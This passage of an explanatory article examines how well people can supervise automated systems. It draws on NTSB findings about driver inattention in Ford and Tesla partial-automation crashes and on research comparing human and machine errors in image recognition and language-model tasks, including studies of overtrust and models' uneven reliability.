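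Nobody has found a comparable benefit from adding automatic steering. In the IIHS study that the NTSB relies on, Cicchino (2024) compared Nissans and BMWs from 2013 to 2019 that had partial automation with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features. After adjustment for differences such as headlight quality, the cars with partial automation did not crash less often. This result from older cars made by two manufacturers may not hold for newer hands-free systems. It also does not show that partial automation makes driving more dangerous.

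One possible explanation is that drivers offset the benefit by paying less attention. Several studies of everyday driving have found that people handle phones and other devices more, and look away for longer, when partial automation is on. Safeguards reduce this less than one might hope. Mueller and colleagues (2025) found that drivers using a system that required hands on the wheel took them off often enough to get a first warning every 3.2 miles on average. Homendy describes research by the IIHS and MIT in which drivers learned the sequence of warnings and used the time within it to do other things. She uses adaptive cruise control in her own car but leaves the lane-centring off because "I will get distracted."

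The way a car steers may affect how much drivers disengage. Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) found that drivers stayed more engaged with a system that shared the steering with them and kept to the lane less precisely. The car's small but noticeable imperfections seem to have discouraged drivers from leaving everything to it. This approach cannot work when the driver's hands are off the wheel.

### Earlier Tesla crashes and the missing reports

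The NTSB had already investigated four crashes of cars using Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation system. Cars hit articulated lorries in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and in Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019. In 2018 one hit a stationary fire engine in Culver City, California, and another hit a highway crash barrier in Mountain View, California. Three of the crashes were fatal, and the NTSB found overreliance on automation in all four. At the time, Autopilot judged drivers' attention by the force of their hands on the wheel. It was on for 37 minutes of the Williston trip and detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds. The Mountain View driver had been playing a game on his phone. The NTSB asked six manufacturers to find a better way to monitor drivers. Ford was not among them because it did not yet make cars with partial automation, but the camera it later used to monitor drivers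 was the kind of improvement the NTSB wanted.

It is unclear how often such crashes happen. Since 2021 NHTSA has required manufacturers to report certain serious crashes in which partial automation was on within the previous 30 seconds. By December 2025 Tesla had reported 2,439, about 85% of the total, and Ford 35. These counts are little evidence of whose cars are safer, because manufacturers can report only the crashes they know about. Tesla learned of most of its crashes from data that its cars sent automatically. Ford's data programmes did not transmit whether the airbags had deployed. Ford found out about the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on an owners' forum, and about the Philadelphia crash after a month, when an NTSB investigator called.

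Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counted 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in July 2026, the most in any month. Four were fatal. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, described further deaths and questioned how much the public can learn from the redacted federal records. Calculating crash rates from such counts would require the distance driven with the systems on, which the NTSB asked NHTSA in 2017 to make manufacturers report.

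### New standards and the NTSB's recommendations

In May 2024, NHTSA adopted a US braking standard that covers the kind of obstacle the Fords hit. Most new cars must comply by September 2029. Their emergency braking will have to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, and at least activate at speeds up to about 90 mph, including at night. If the Philadelphia driver had kept to 45 mph, a car that met the standard would have been required to stop in time.

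At the speeds the two cars were going, the standard requires some braking but does not specify how much. The NTSB calculated that if the San Antonio car had begun braking 146 feet from the Honda, where a car going 62 mph would need to, it would have hit the Honda at about 39 mph. According to one analysis of US crash data, this would reduce the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%. Such braking would help even a driver who never looked up. But a system that only just met the standard could start braking later, which would make the benefit smaller.

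Tests have also become harder. In 2025 the IIHS raised the speed of its emergency braking test to 43 mph, which is still far below the speed of either Ford. Euro NCAP now tests whether adaptive cruise control responds to a stationary vehicle at speeds up to about 81 mph. Its driver-monitoring rules cover a phone held near the top of the steering wheel, and the IIHS tests whether monitoring systems detect a driver holding a phone-like object. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026, but the United States had no equivalent requirement when the NTSB reported.

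The NTSB recommended that Ford's monitoring systems add up short glances away from the road, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone, and warn drivers sooner. It also recommended that BlueCruise work only when emergency braking is on, and that it limit speeding more tightly. It asked NHTSA to require better driver monitoring in all new cars with partial automation, along with crash recorders that cover these systems and automatic crash reports to the manufacturer. It asked the US Department of Transportation for design guidelines, including maximum speeds that match what a car's safety systems can handle.

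The NTSB cannot enforce its recommendations, and NHTSA had been slow to act on similar requests. In 2025 NHTSA dropped a plan to consider recording requirements for partial automation. It also missed Congress's November 2024 deadline for a rule requiring new cars to have technology that detects impaired drivers. It had made more progress on driver monitoring. In November 2025 it presented early research results, and it told the NTSB that NHTSA could develop a standard itself. The changes the NTSB wants from Ford would apply only to new vehicles, not to the Mach-Es already on the road.

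## Image recognition experiments: do machines and people make the same mistakes?

The software in the Uber and Ford cars failed to recognise a pedestrian and a stopped car that an attentive driver would probably have noticed. A few crashes can't show how often machines fail on cases that people find easy. Vision researchers can measure this by showing the same images to people and to image-recognition software, then comparing which ones each gets wrong. A person could correct more of the software's mistakes when the two sets of mistakes overlap less.

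### How to measure shared errors

Two observers who are usually right will agree most of the time, even if their errors have nothing to do with each other. Error consistency (κ) corrects for this. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted it from Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists and doctors use to compare raters:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

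Here two observers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. Observed agreement is the share of images on which they agree. Expected agreement is the share on which they would agree if their errors were unrelated.

Suppose a person and a machine each classify 100 images and get 90 right. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the images and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so expected agreement is 0.82. If they share one error, each makes nine errors that the other does not. They then disagree on 18 images and agree on 82, and κ is 0. If they share five errors, they agree on 90 images, and κ is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.44.

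| Errors in common | Observed agreement | κ | Machine errors that the person gets right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.80 | −0.11 | 10 of 10 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0 | 9 of 10 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 5 of 10 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1 | 0 of 10 |

The last column shows roughly the correction rate a supervisor could achieve by ignoring the machine and judging each image afresh. It is not quite the correction rate itself, because the person here answers without seeing the machine's answer.

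Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when two observers are equally accurate, κ can be interpreted as the proportion of images on which one copies the other. A κ of 0.44 is what would result if one observer copied the other on 44% of the images and answered independently on the rest.

κ cannot reach 1 if the person and the machine differ in accuracy. If a person gets 95 of 100 images right and a machine gets 75, κ is only 0.27 even when the machine fails on every image the person fails on. A low κ may therefore reflect a gap in skill more than a difference in which images the two find hard.

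### Accuracy caught up before error patterns did

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 convolutional neural networks, then the standard kind of image-recognition software. All the networks had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The human answers came mostly from an earlier experiment in which ten people saw altered pictures for a fifth of a second each and sorted them into 16 categories, such as dog, car and chair.

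One set of 1,280 pictures combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. On these, κ averaged 0.331 between pairs of people but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network. AlexNet, a much less accurate network from 2012, scored slightly higher, at 0.080. The networks shared far more errors with one another than with people. On silhouettes, however, the more accurate networks did err more like people than the less accurate ones.

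A year later, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, such as sketches, rotated photographs and pictures with added noise. The best models, most of which were trained on much larger image collections, now matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the sets. The more accurate models also made more humanlike errors on five sets, including sketches and silhouettes, but not on the other 12.

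Klein and colleagues later reanalysed these results by resampling the answers to estimate how much each κ might vary by chance. The gap between people and machines held up, but most of the differences between models did not. When the researchers ranked the models by κ, every model's confidence interval overlapped with those of its neighbours. Even with 400 images, the interval around a single κ can be about 0.2 wide, so the researchers recommend using at least 1,000 images.

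By then, newer models had learned from huge collections of web images, which include plenty of blurred and noisy pictures like those in the older tests. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore made six new distortions that were unlikely to be in the models' training data. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of other photographs, and another scatters small patches of other pictures over the photograph. Nineteen people had 2.5 seconds to look at each image. The best human scores averaged 55% across the distortions, while the best model averaged 68%.

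The κ between models and people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45 according to the caption of the results chart, but from 0 to 0.4 according to the main text. Li and colleagues conclude that models have become more accurate without becoming more humanlike. This is less certain than it sounds, because only one person saw each distorted image. It is therefore impossible to calculate how consistent people are with one another, which makes it hard to say whether 0.45 is low.

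### Silhouettes: 34 models beat people, and four erred like them

*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, August 2026) did include a human comparison. It covers 45 models, including 23 commercial models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families. Its main test reuses the earlier experiment's silhouettes, which are outlines filled in with black so that only the shape remains. Ten people had classified each of the 80 images. They got 71.9% right on average, and the average κ between pairs of them was 0.489.

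Thirty-four of the 45 models were more accurate than the average person, but only four of those reached the human κ of 0.489. The median κ of the other 30 was about 78% of that figure. Accuracy was a poor guide to which of two models erred more like people, since the more accurate model had the lower κ in 37% of pairs.

The table lists the four models, along with two later Claude models and an older network, ViT-B/16. The last column, calculated from the accuracies and κ, estimates how many of each observer's errors were on images that an average person got right.

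| Observer | Accuracy | κ with people | Errors that an average person got right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average person | 72% | 0.489 | about 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 0.589 | 22% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78% | 0.536 | 27% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 0.510 | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85% | 0.493 | roughly 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79% | 0.389 | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 0.319 | 39% |
| ViT-B/16 | 76% | 0.218 | 54% |

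The figure for GPT-5.4 Pro is rough because six of its 80 answers were unusable.

Claude Opus 4.6 and ViT-B/16 were almost equally accurate, with 18 and 19 errors respectively. An average person would have correctly identified about ten of the images that ViT-B/16 got wrong, but only four of those that Claude Opus 4.6 got wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 is therefore harder for a human supervisor to correct, because its mistakes are more like a person's.

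A model can have a low κ without making absurd errors. An average person correctly identified about 38% of the images that Claude Opus 4.8 got wrong, much the same as for images that another person got wrong. The model made fewer mistakes than people did, and many of them were on images that people also found hard.

Li and colleagues describe better performance on their benchmark as a sign of "less human-like" vision. The four models beat the average person at recognizing silhouettes but still tended to fail on the same silhouettes that people did, which is a counterexample to the broader claim that accurate machine vision must make different mistakes from people.

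The evidence for this is thin, though. GPT-5.4 Pro passed the human figure by only 0.004, and even Claude Opus 4.6's confidence interval includes it. With 45 models and 80 images, one or two models could have passed the human figure by chance. The similarity also didn't carry over to the next release, Claude Opus 4.7, where κ fell to 0.329.

It also did not extend to other tasks. In one, models had to say which of three objects was the odd one out. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer as most people 40% of the time, compared with 39% for always naming the same position. GPT-5.5 did best, at 56%, but people who repeated the test matched the usual human choice 86% of the time.

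Even if a model made exactly the same mistakes as people, that would not prove it sees as they do. Geirhos and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that two observers who use the same method should make similar errors, but similar errors can also come from different methods.

### Why machines and people fail on different images

One explanation is that machines learn *shortcuts*, rules that work on the training images but are not the ones their designers intended. If nearly every boat in the training photographs is on water, a network can score well by recognising water. A network that does this will fail to recognise a boat in a car park, which no person would find difficult.

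Models probably took a shortcut in one LAION-C test, which scatters patches over photographs. At the strongest setting, the patches hide about 92% of the object. Averaged over all settings, the best model got 53% of these images right, compared with 36% for the best person. Li and colleagues suspect that the models used the visible parts of the background. If so, the shortcut helped them outperform people here, but it could also cause an absurd error when the background is misleading.

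Shortcuts come from the training data, so models that learn from the same images should acquire similar shortcuts. Consistent with this, Geirhos and colleagues found in 2021 that two different networks trained on the same images had more errors in common than two copies of one network trained on different images.

#### Texture or shape?

The best-known shortcut is texture. In the experiment that mixed shapes and textures, one picture had the outline of an aeroplane and the surface of a clock. When people named one of the two objects in these pictures, they named the one matching the shape about 96% of the time. Networks trained on ImageNet more often classified the pictures by texture, and many researchers concluded that these networks recognise objects mainly by their surfaces.

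Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute this. They point out that the false texture covered the background as well as the object, so the network had more texture than shape to work with. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have made them favour shape.

These researchers removed one visual cue at a time, rather than setting two against each other, and measured how much accuracy remained. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away the texture. When they cut the image into small squares and shuffled them, which destroys the shapes of an object's parts, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. The same network kept 62% when trained with a more modern method.

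So the older network depended more on local shape, which people can do without, than on texture. But the researchers chose most of their photographs because a ResNet-50 had classified them most confidently, and a different selection might have given a different result.

How the test images are chosen can matter a great deal. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) describes an experiment in which researchers cropped photographs until most people could no longer recognise the object. The last small crop cut people's success rate by 71 percentage points but the machines' by only 14, which suggested that machines were missing some feature essential to human vision. When other researchers let a machine choose the crops, the machine's performance dropped more sharply than people's.

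#### What the training rewards

Burgert and colleagues also cite *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), which traced the preference for texture mainly to how networks are trained, and less to how they are built. Training objectives also seem to matter for silhouettes. In Athreya and Malladi's results, BEiT and MAE, which learned by filling in hidden parts of images, had the two lowest values of κ, 0.17 and 0.19. CLIP, which learned to match images with their captions, reached 0.45.

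Captions may encourage a network to pick out the things people talk about, but this can't be the whole explanation, because SigLIP also learned from captions and reached only 0.37, while DINOv2 reached 0.44 without captions or labels. The networks also differed in their training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the training objective.

#### Fine detail

Some of the difference may come from what people and machines can see. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, blurred test images before a version of CLIP classified them. Blurring is a form of low-pass filtering, which removes fine detail and keeps coarse patterns. Without retraining, the model's κ with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37 on the 17 image sets from 2021, compared with an average of 0.43 between people. The model also began to choose shape over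 texture as often as people did.

The idea of shrinking the images came from Imagen, an image generator that had set the previous record κ of 0.31 when researchers used it to classify images. Those researchers had suggested that learning to generate images made Imagen more humanlike. But Imagen also shrinks each image to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. When Wolff and colleagues shrank the images for CLIP in the same way, its κ rose to 0.35, so the shrinking alone could explain Imagen's result.

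Their explanation is that the people in these experiments had only a fifth of a second to look. In so short a time, human vision picks up coarse patterns much better than fine ones. The amount of blur that worked best for the model was close to what measurements of human vision predict. So part of the gap came from the test itself, which gave the machines detail that people had no time to take in.

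Blurring also lowered the model's accuracy from 78% to 72%, the human average. Wolff and colleagues argue that some loss of this kind is unavoidable, because a machine that outperforms people must use features that people don't. They calculated that the highest κ any model could reach on these images is 0.674, at an accuracy of 67%. As accuracy approaches 100%, the highest possible κ falls to zero.

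The blurred version makes more errors, and more of them are on images that people also get wrong. A designer who wants a system that works well with a human supervisor therefore has little reason to blur the images.

### From laboratory images to a supervisor's job

A supervisor usually has more than a fifth of a second to look at an image. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, measured how much viewing time matters by asking 153 people questions about 960 images, most of them with two possible answers. People who saw an image for 80 milliseconds and only then read the question were right 67% of the time, and 13 of the 20 models tested did better. When people read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they were right 81% of the time, and only six models did better. Whether a machine seems to see better than people may therefore depend on how long the people had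 to look.

The error patterns of models and people still differed when people had time. The highest κ between a model and people was about 0.4, compared with 0.63 between one person and the majority of the others. About three quarters of the questions that the stronger models got right and most people got wrong came from three benchmarks, where the answer often depended on small details in a large image. People could not zoom in, so a supervisor with a better screen might answer some of these correctly.

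The study also included 518 questions that people answered correctly when they had time. Only two of these were missed by at least nine of the eleven stronger models. These models still made mistakes that people would not, but rarely all on the same question. A supervisor who learns where one model fails may therefore have to learn this again for the next model.

Reading charts is closer to office work than naming silhouettes is. In *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models*, Verma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 851 questions about charts and found that every model's errors followed a different pattern from people's. The best model, GPT-4V, is now several generations old, so the result may not hold for current models.

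A more basic difficulty is that κ works worst for the machines that people most often supervise, which are right nearly all the time. If a machine makes no errors on a test, κ is 0 however many the person makes, and if neither makes any, κ is undefined. Suppose a person and a machine each get 98 of 100 images right. If they have no errors in common, κ is about −0.02, close to what unrelated errors would give. If they have one in common, κ is 0.49, which is higher than people score with one another on silhouettes.

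Researchers make the images harder to measure errors more reliably, and Klein and colleagues recommend aiming for an accuracy of around 75%. But these are errors on silhouettes and scrambled photographs. An autopilot or a driving system makes its rare errors on more ordinary input, and those errors may follow different patterns.

κ also ignores what the wrong answer was. If a blurry picture shows a cat, and the person says "dog" while the machine says "truck", κ counts this as agreement because both are wrong. A supervisor might well notice that "truck" is absurd and reject it, even without knowing the right answer. On such images, κ makes the machine look harder to supervise than it is.

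Most of these tests also use single still images. Such a test could have detected the several wrong labels that Uber's software gave Elaine Herzberg, but not that the software discarded her earlier positions each time the label changed. The participants also didn't have to supervise a machine. They knew that every image needed an answer, and they gave theirs without first seeing the machine's.

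## Language models that solve hard problems and fail easy ones

Each of these image tests covers one kind of task. A language model such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini will attempt almost any task a person can put into words, so its supervisor also has to judge which kinds to trust it with. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of how uneven these models' abilities can be. Language models have reached gold-medal level at the world finals of a university programming contest, yet models from several companies could not reliably count how many coffee mugs in a picture had no steam.

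Researchers call this unevenness the *jagged frontier*, a phrase from a 2023 experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants access to GPT-4. According to *Human Learning about AI*, the consultants became less productive when they misjudged whether GPT-4 could do a task.

### Easy questions chosen to make models fail

Kelly and colleagues at Google built their exam from questions that people find easy. They began with mistakes that users had posted on social media after new models came out, and grouped these and similar failures under 23 basic skills, such as counting objects or putting a list in order. They then wrote new questions that each tested one skill. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to agree that the question was simple to explain, that people could solve it without expertise,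 and that a failure would look absurd, which the team called "Shock Value".

The team wrote four variants of each of these "seed" questions, changing names, layout or other details but testing the same skill at the same difficulty. Each variant also had to be answered wrongly by at least one model from a panel that had grown to seven. This produced 315 families of five prompts.

Four people then tried each seed question with only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. The team discarded 64 families because fewer than three of the four people solved the seed, and another 115 after an audit found problems such as ambiguous wording or wrong reference answers. It also dropped one variant from each remaining family. That left 544 prompts in 136 families of four, and 316 of the prompts include an image.

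The exam doesn't measure how often models fail on everyday questions, since the team looked for questions that models would fail. But the team didn't use most of the models it later tested to choose those questions, as 16 of the 18 models in the main comparison came out after it had finished collecting them.

These questions take people some effort too. On the final seeds, people typically took about a minute and got 9% of their answers wrong. The reviewer attributed all of these errors to human slips.

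### Right once or right every time

Kelly and colleagues gave each prompt to each model six times. The usual score is the share of attempts that are right, but someone who relies on a model for routine work needs it to be right every time. The researchers therefore also calculated the chance that four attempts drawn at random from the six would all be right.

Suppose a model answers correctly in five of six attempts. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six attempts, and only 5 of them leave out the wrong answer. The model's accuracy is 83%, but the chance that four attempts chosen at random are all correct is 5/15, or 33%.

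| Correct attempts out of 6 | Single-try accuracy | Chance that at least one of four is right | Chance that all four are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% | 7% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 33% | 93% | 0% |
| 1 | 17% | 67% | 0% |

The strictest score applies this to a whole family by multiplying the chances for its four prompts. A model that makes one mistake in its 24 attempts at a family has 96% single-try accuracy but a strict family score of only 33%.

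The best five models got between 96% and 98% of single attempts right, but their strict family scores averaged 85.8%. The table shows five of the 18 models and gives separate strict scores for families that test mathematics and rule-following and families that test vision.

| Model | Single-try accuracy | Strict family score | Strict score, maths and rules | Strict score, vision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
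| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 92.5% | 68.9% | 93.3% | 47.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

Kelly and colleagues conclude that the leading models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks and fail mostly because they use it inconsistently. Their evidence is that the top models solved nearly every family at least once, but this is a generous test, because one correct answer to any of a family's four prompts counts as solving it. The conclusion looks wrong for GPT-6.2 Astra, which had a 97.9% chance of getting a prompt right at least once in four tries and a 97.5% chance of getting it right all four times. Almost all of its mistakes were therefore on a few prompts that it missed nearly every time.

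A supervisor could often catch Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's mistakes by asking it the same question several times, because its answers would disagree. But if GPT-6.2 Astra made a mistake, its second attempt would probably be wrong too.

Testing a model on similar questions can also miss failures. When one of the 12 best models failed in a family of four prompts, it usually failed on just one and got the other three right on all six attempts. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, while the other three caused few errors. A supervisor who tried only those three could reasonably conclude that the model can do this kind of task. Checking with a second company's model might not help either, because it could fail on the same prompt.

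### Wrong answers that look reasonable

Vision errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image and miscounting objects. A language model assigned these causes, so the figure is approximate, but a second model's classifications gave 72%.

Giving a model more time to reason did little to improve its vision. Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score on maths and rules fell from 97.5% to 55.1% at its low reasoning setting, but its vision score fell by only about three points. A supervisor who turns up the reasoning setting after finding a mistake may therefore fix the model's arithmetic but not its counting.

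The team chose questions on which failure would look absurd, but many of the wrong answers did not look absurd on their own. In about 40% of the cases where a model failed a prompt, its answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. If a picture shows four mugs without steam and the model reports five, a supervisor who hasn't counted them sees a plausible number. In another 8%, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle and overlooked a changed detail, or accepted a false premise. A supervisor who knows the familiar puzzle may make the same mistake.

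The models seldom declined to answer, but some expressed doubt or offered alternatives. Anthropic's models hedged in this way in 39% of their failures, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. Kelly and colleagues did not count how often the models hedged when they were right, so it is unclear whether a supervisor should treat hedging as a warning.

### Does human difficulty predict where a model fails?

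Across the exam's categories, people and models found different things hard. People were least accurate on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Models did badly at counting objects and reading text in images, which were among the easiest categories for people. Over the 19 categories with enough questions, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. (This compares the ranking of categories, whereas the κ of the previous section compares errors on individual items.)

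Part of this may come from how the team chose the questions. The human scores cover all 315 candidate seeds, while the model scores cover only the 136 that survived, and the team kept only questions that a model had got wrong. If models are good at logic, a logic question has to be tricky for a model to fail it, and people will find it tricky too, whereas a simple picture may be enough to make a model miscount. The selection could therefore make people look worse at the skills where models are strong. The result is good evidence that people and models can differ in this way, but the size of the correlation would probably be different for ordinary questions.

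Other studies have found that how hard people find a question does predict model errors to some extent. The best known, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024), tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical jobs such as reformatting a schedule. Within each type of task, the models generally made more errors on questions that people surveyed for the study expected to be harder.

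Zhou and colleagues found almost no level of difficulty at which the language models they tested were safe to rely on. Some models that could add very long numbers failed at a sum like 3,913 plus 92. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty and showed no clear gain on easy ones. Newer models had also largely stopped avoiding questions they could not answer, and gave plausible wrong answers instead.

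Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave models 58 puzzles from the *New York Times* Spelling Bee, in which players make words from seven letters. They compared the words the models found with those found by 10,000 human players per puzzle. The models were somewhat more likely to miss words that people missed, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.42. But they also missed "data", "loll" and "acai" at least 94% of the time, which at least 83% of players found. The players could use hints, and stronger models may do better, since those tested were small or mid-sized.

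*SciPredict* (2026) reports a clearer relationship, in which models predicted the results of scientific experiments more accurately when human experts had rated those experiments as easier. The experts' ratings predicted the models' accuracy better than the models' own ratings did.

These results are consistent with each other if the difficulty people have with a task predicts model errors better within a type of task than between types. A supervisor can reasonably expect a model to have more trouble with a long sum than a short one, but has much less reason to conclude that a model which can do the long sum can also count mugs. Even within one type of task, lower difficulty only makes an error less likely, so the supervisor can't stop checking the easy cases.

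### How things have changed since 2024

The models that Zhou and colleagues tested are now old, and their study did not include models that use newer reasoning techniques. After publication, they collected examples of the same problems in models released later in 2024, including OpenAI's o1-preview, but this evidence is anecdotal.

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) tested this more systematically in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*. Developers had stopped using many older tests once models scored around 95%, because they assumed the remaining errors came from faulty questions. The researchers checked samples from 15 such tests and removed or corrected the faulty questions. On most of the tests, bad questions or answers had caused more than half of the models' apparent failures. But even after the corrections, on most tests no model got everything right. In one question,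 somebody stirs coffee with a pen, which is a bad idea because "it got full of ink". Most of the models took "it" to mean the pen rather than the coffee.

Failures on easy questions have since become less common. On Humanity's First Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol had a strict family score of 54.2%, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Sol, scored 86.9%. Neither model was on the panels that the team used to select questions, so the gain is a fairly good sign of real progress on easy tasks. Zhou and colleagues found that progress comes mostly on hard questions. That no longer seems true, but their warning that no range of easy questions is entirely safe still holds, at least for questions like these.

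As the models improve, though, it becomes harder for a supervisor to help. GPT-6.2 Astra would get about 22 of 1,000 prompts like these wrong. If a person had the raters' 9% error rate, made mistakes unrelated to the model's, and always preferred their own answers, they would correct about 20 of those errors but add about 90 new ones. To do better, they would have to answer every question independently and then recheck each disagreement.

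### Irrelevant information in an exam

A supervisor might ask a model which problems it finds easy and concentrate on the others. An experiment in *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) suggests that this approach could fail. Akimitsu gave 38 models an exam of 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each in two versions, one of which included a short passage that looked relevant but had no bearing on the answer. In separate conversations, the models rated the problems' difficulty without solving them.

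The irrelevant passage lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points overall. It did the most damage to problems that a model had rated as easy:

| Model's own rating of the problem | Accuracy without the passage | Accuracy with the passage | Loss (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easiest quarter | 66.6% | 49.0% | 17.6 |
| Second quarter | 67.7% | 53.4% | 14.3 |
| Third quarter | 59.4% | 49.1% | 10.2 |
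| Hardest quarter | 38.1% | 32.0% | 6.1 |

Part of this pattern arises because an irrelevant passage cannot lower a model's score on a problem it never solves. Such pairings of model and problem made up 42% of the hardest quarter but only 14% of the easiest. When Akimitsu left them out, the link between the rating and the loss became weaker and only marginally significant, and when he left out all pairings solved less than half the time, it was no longer significant. The passage clearly does harm on problems that models rate as easy, but the evidence that it does more harm there than on harder ones is weaker than it appears from the table.

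"Easy" here also means that the model rated the problem as easy. Most people could not solve any of these problems. Akimitsu suggests that human reviewers are least likely to check the problems a model rates as easy, which is plausible, but the experiment had no human reviewers.

When Akimitsu asked the models for an explanation, they gave one 93% of the time without the irrelevant passage and 92% with it. The final answer followed from the written reasoning in 86% of responses without the passage and 85% with it. But with the passage, the reasoning and the answer were correct less often. A reader who checks that an argument is complete and consistent would therefore notice almost no difference. To catch the mistake, the reader has to solve the problem or compare the answer with something outside the response.

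Models also tend to be overconfident about their own work. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), researchers asked models to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 programming tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its overall success rate. Most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve, so a supervisor might use their estimates to decide what to check first, but not what to leave unchecked. The researchers tested the models with reasoning switched off, and reasoning models may judge themselves better.

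### What people conclude from a hard success

People judge one another's abilities by the difficulty of the tasks they solve or fail. If a colleague solves a hard equation, we assume that they can add, and if they fail at adding, we doubt that they can solve equations. This usually works because human skills build on one another. *Human Learning about AI* calls applying the same reasoning to machines "human projection". When its participants predicted ChatGPT's success at maths problems, they gave human difficulty about half as much weight as when they predicted another person's. ChatGPT's success on those problems had no relation to human difficulty, so the right weight would have been about zero.

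Another experiment in the same paper tested whether experience corrects this. The researchers made one set of problems on which people did better than the AI (78% against 66%) and another on which the AI did better (66% against 23%). Participants decided 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or to the AI, and saw after each decision whether their choice had succeeded. The best policy was to give the AI only the problems that people find hard. At the end, 34% of participants gave the AI every problem. When the researchers removed the AI's name and other humanlike features and called it a "black box", that share fell to 15%.

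People can learn where an AI is weak, but 60 rounds of clear feedback were not enough for many of them. The setting also made learning easier, because the problems came in two labelled types and people saw the result immediately. A supervisor at work usually gets no labels and may never find out about an error they let through.

Vafa and colleagues studied the same kind of inference on a larger scale in 2024. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them the model's answer to a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 examples across 79 subjects and types of puzzle. People generalised selectively. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the model's answer to one did not change anyone's prediction about the other. But when people did generalise, they could be badly wrong. For example, people who saw a model calculate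 an economic quantity correctly became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, which it then got wrong.

Vafa and colleagues trained a small model on these responses to estimate what people would expect of eight language models. They scored how well these expectations matched each model's actual performance. GPT-4 ranked first when a missed opportunity and a wrong answer counted equally, but last when wrong answers counted 99 times as much.

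The models differ very little on this ranking, which has attracted attention because it suggests that more capable models can be more dangerous to rely on. With such a heavy penalty, the score depends almost entirely on how much people would doubt a model on the questions it gets wrong. People would give GPT-4 about a 62% chance of being right on those questions, and the best-matched model about 61%. The bigger problem is that people would expect each of the eight models to succeed on most of the questions it failed.

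In a second part of their study, Zhou and colleagues showed people the models' outputs and asked whether they were correct. People often accepted wrong answers, including on questions they recognised as difficult. Easy additions and a wider range of anagrams were the only tasks where the models made few errors and people checked the answers reliably. Both are simple to verify by redoing a short sum or comparing two sets of letters. Most participants were not experts, so specialists might do better in their own field.

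### Invented court cases

Many lawyers have filed documents citing court cases that a language model invented, although they are specialists who need only a few minutes to check whether a case exists.

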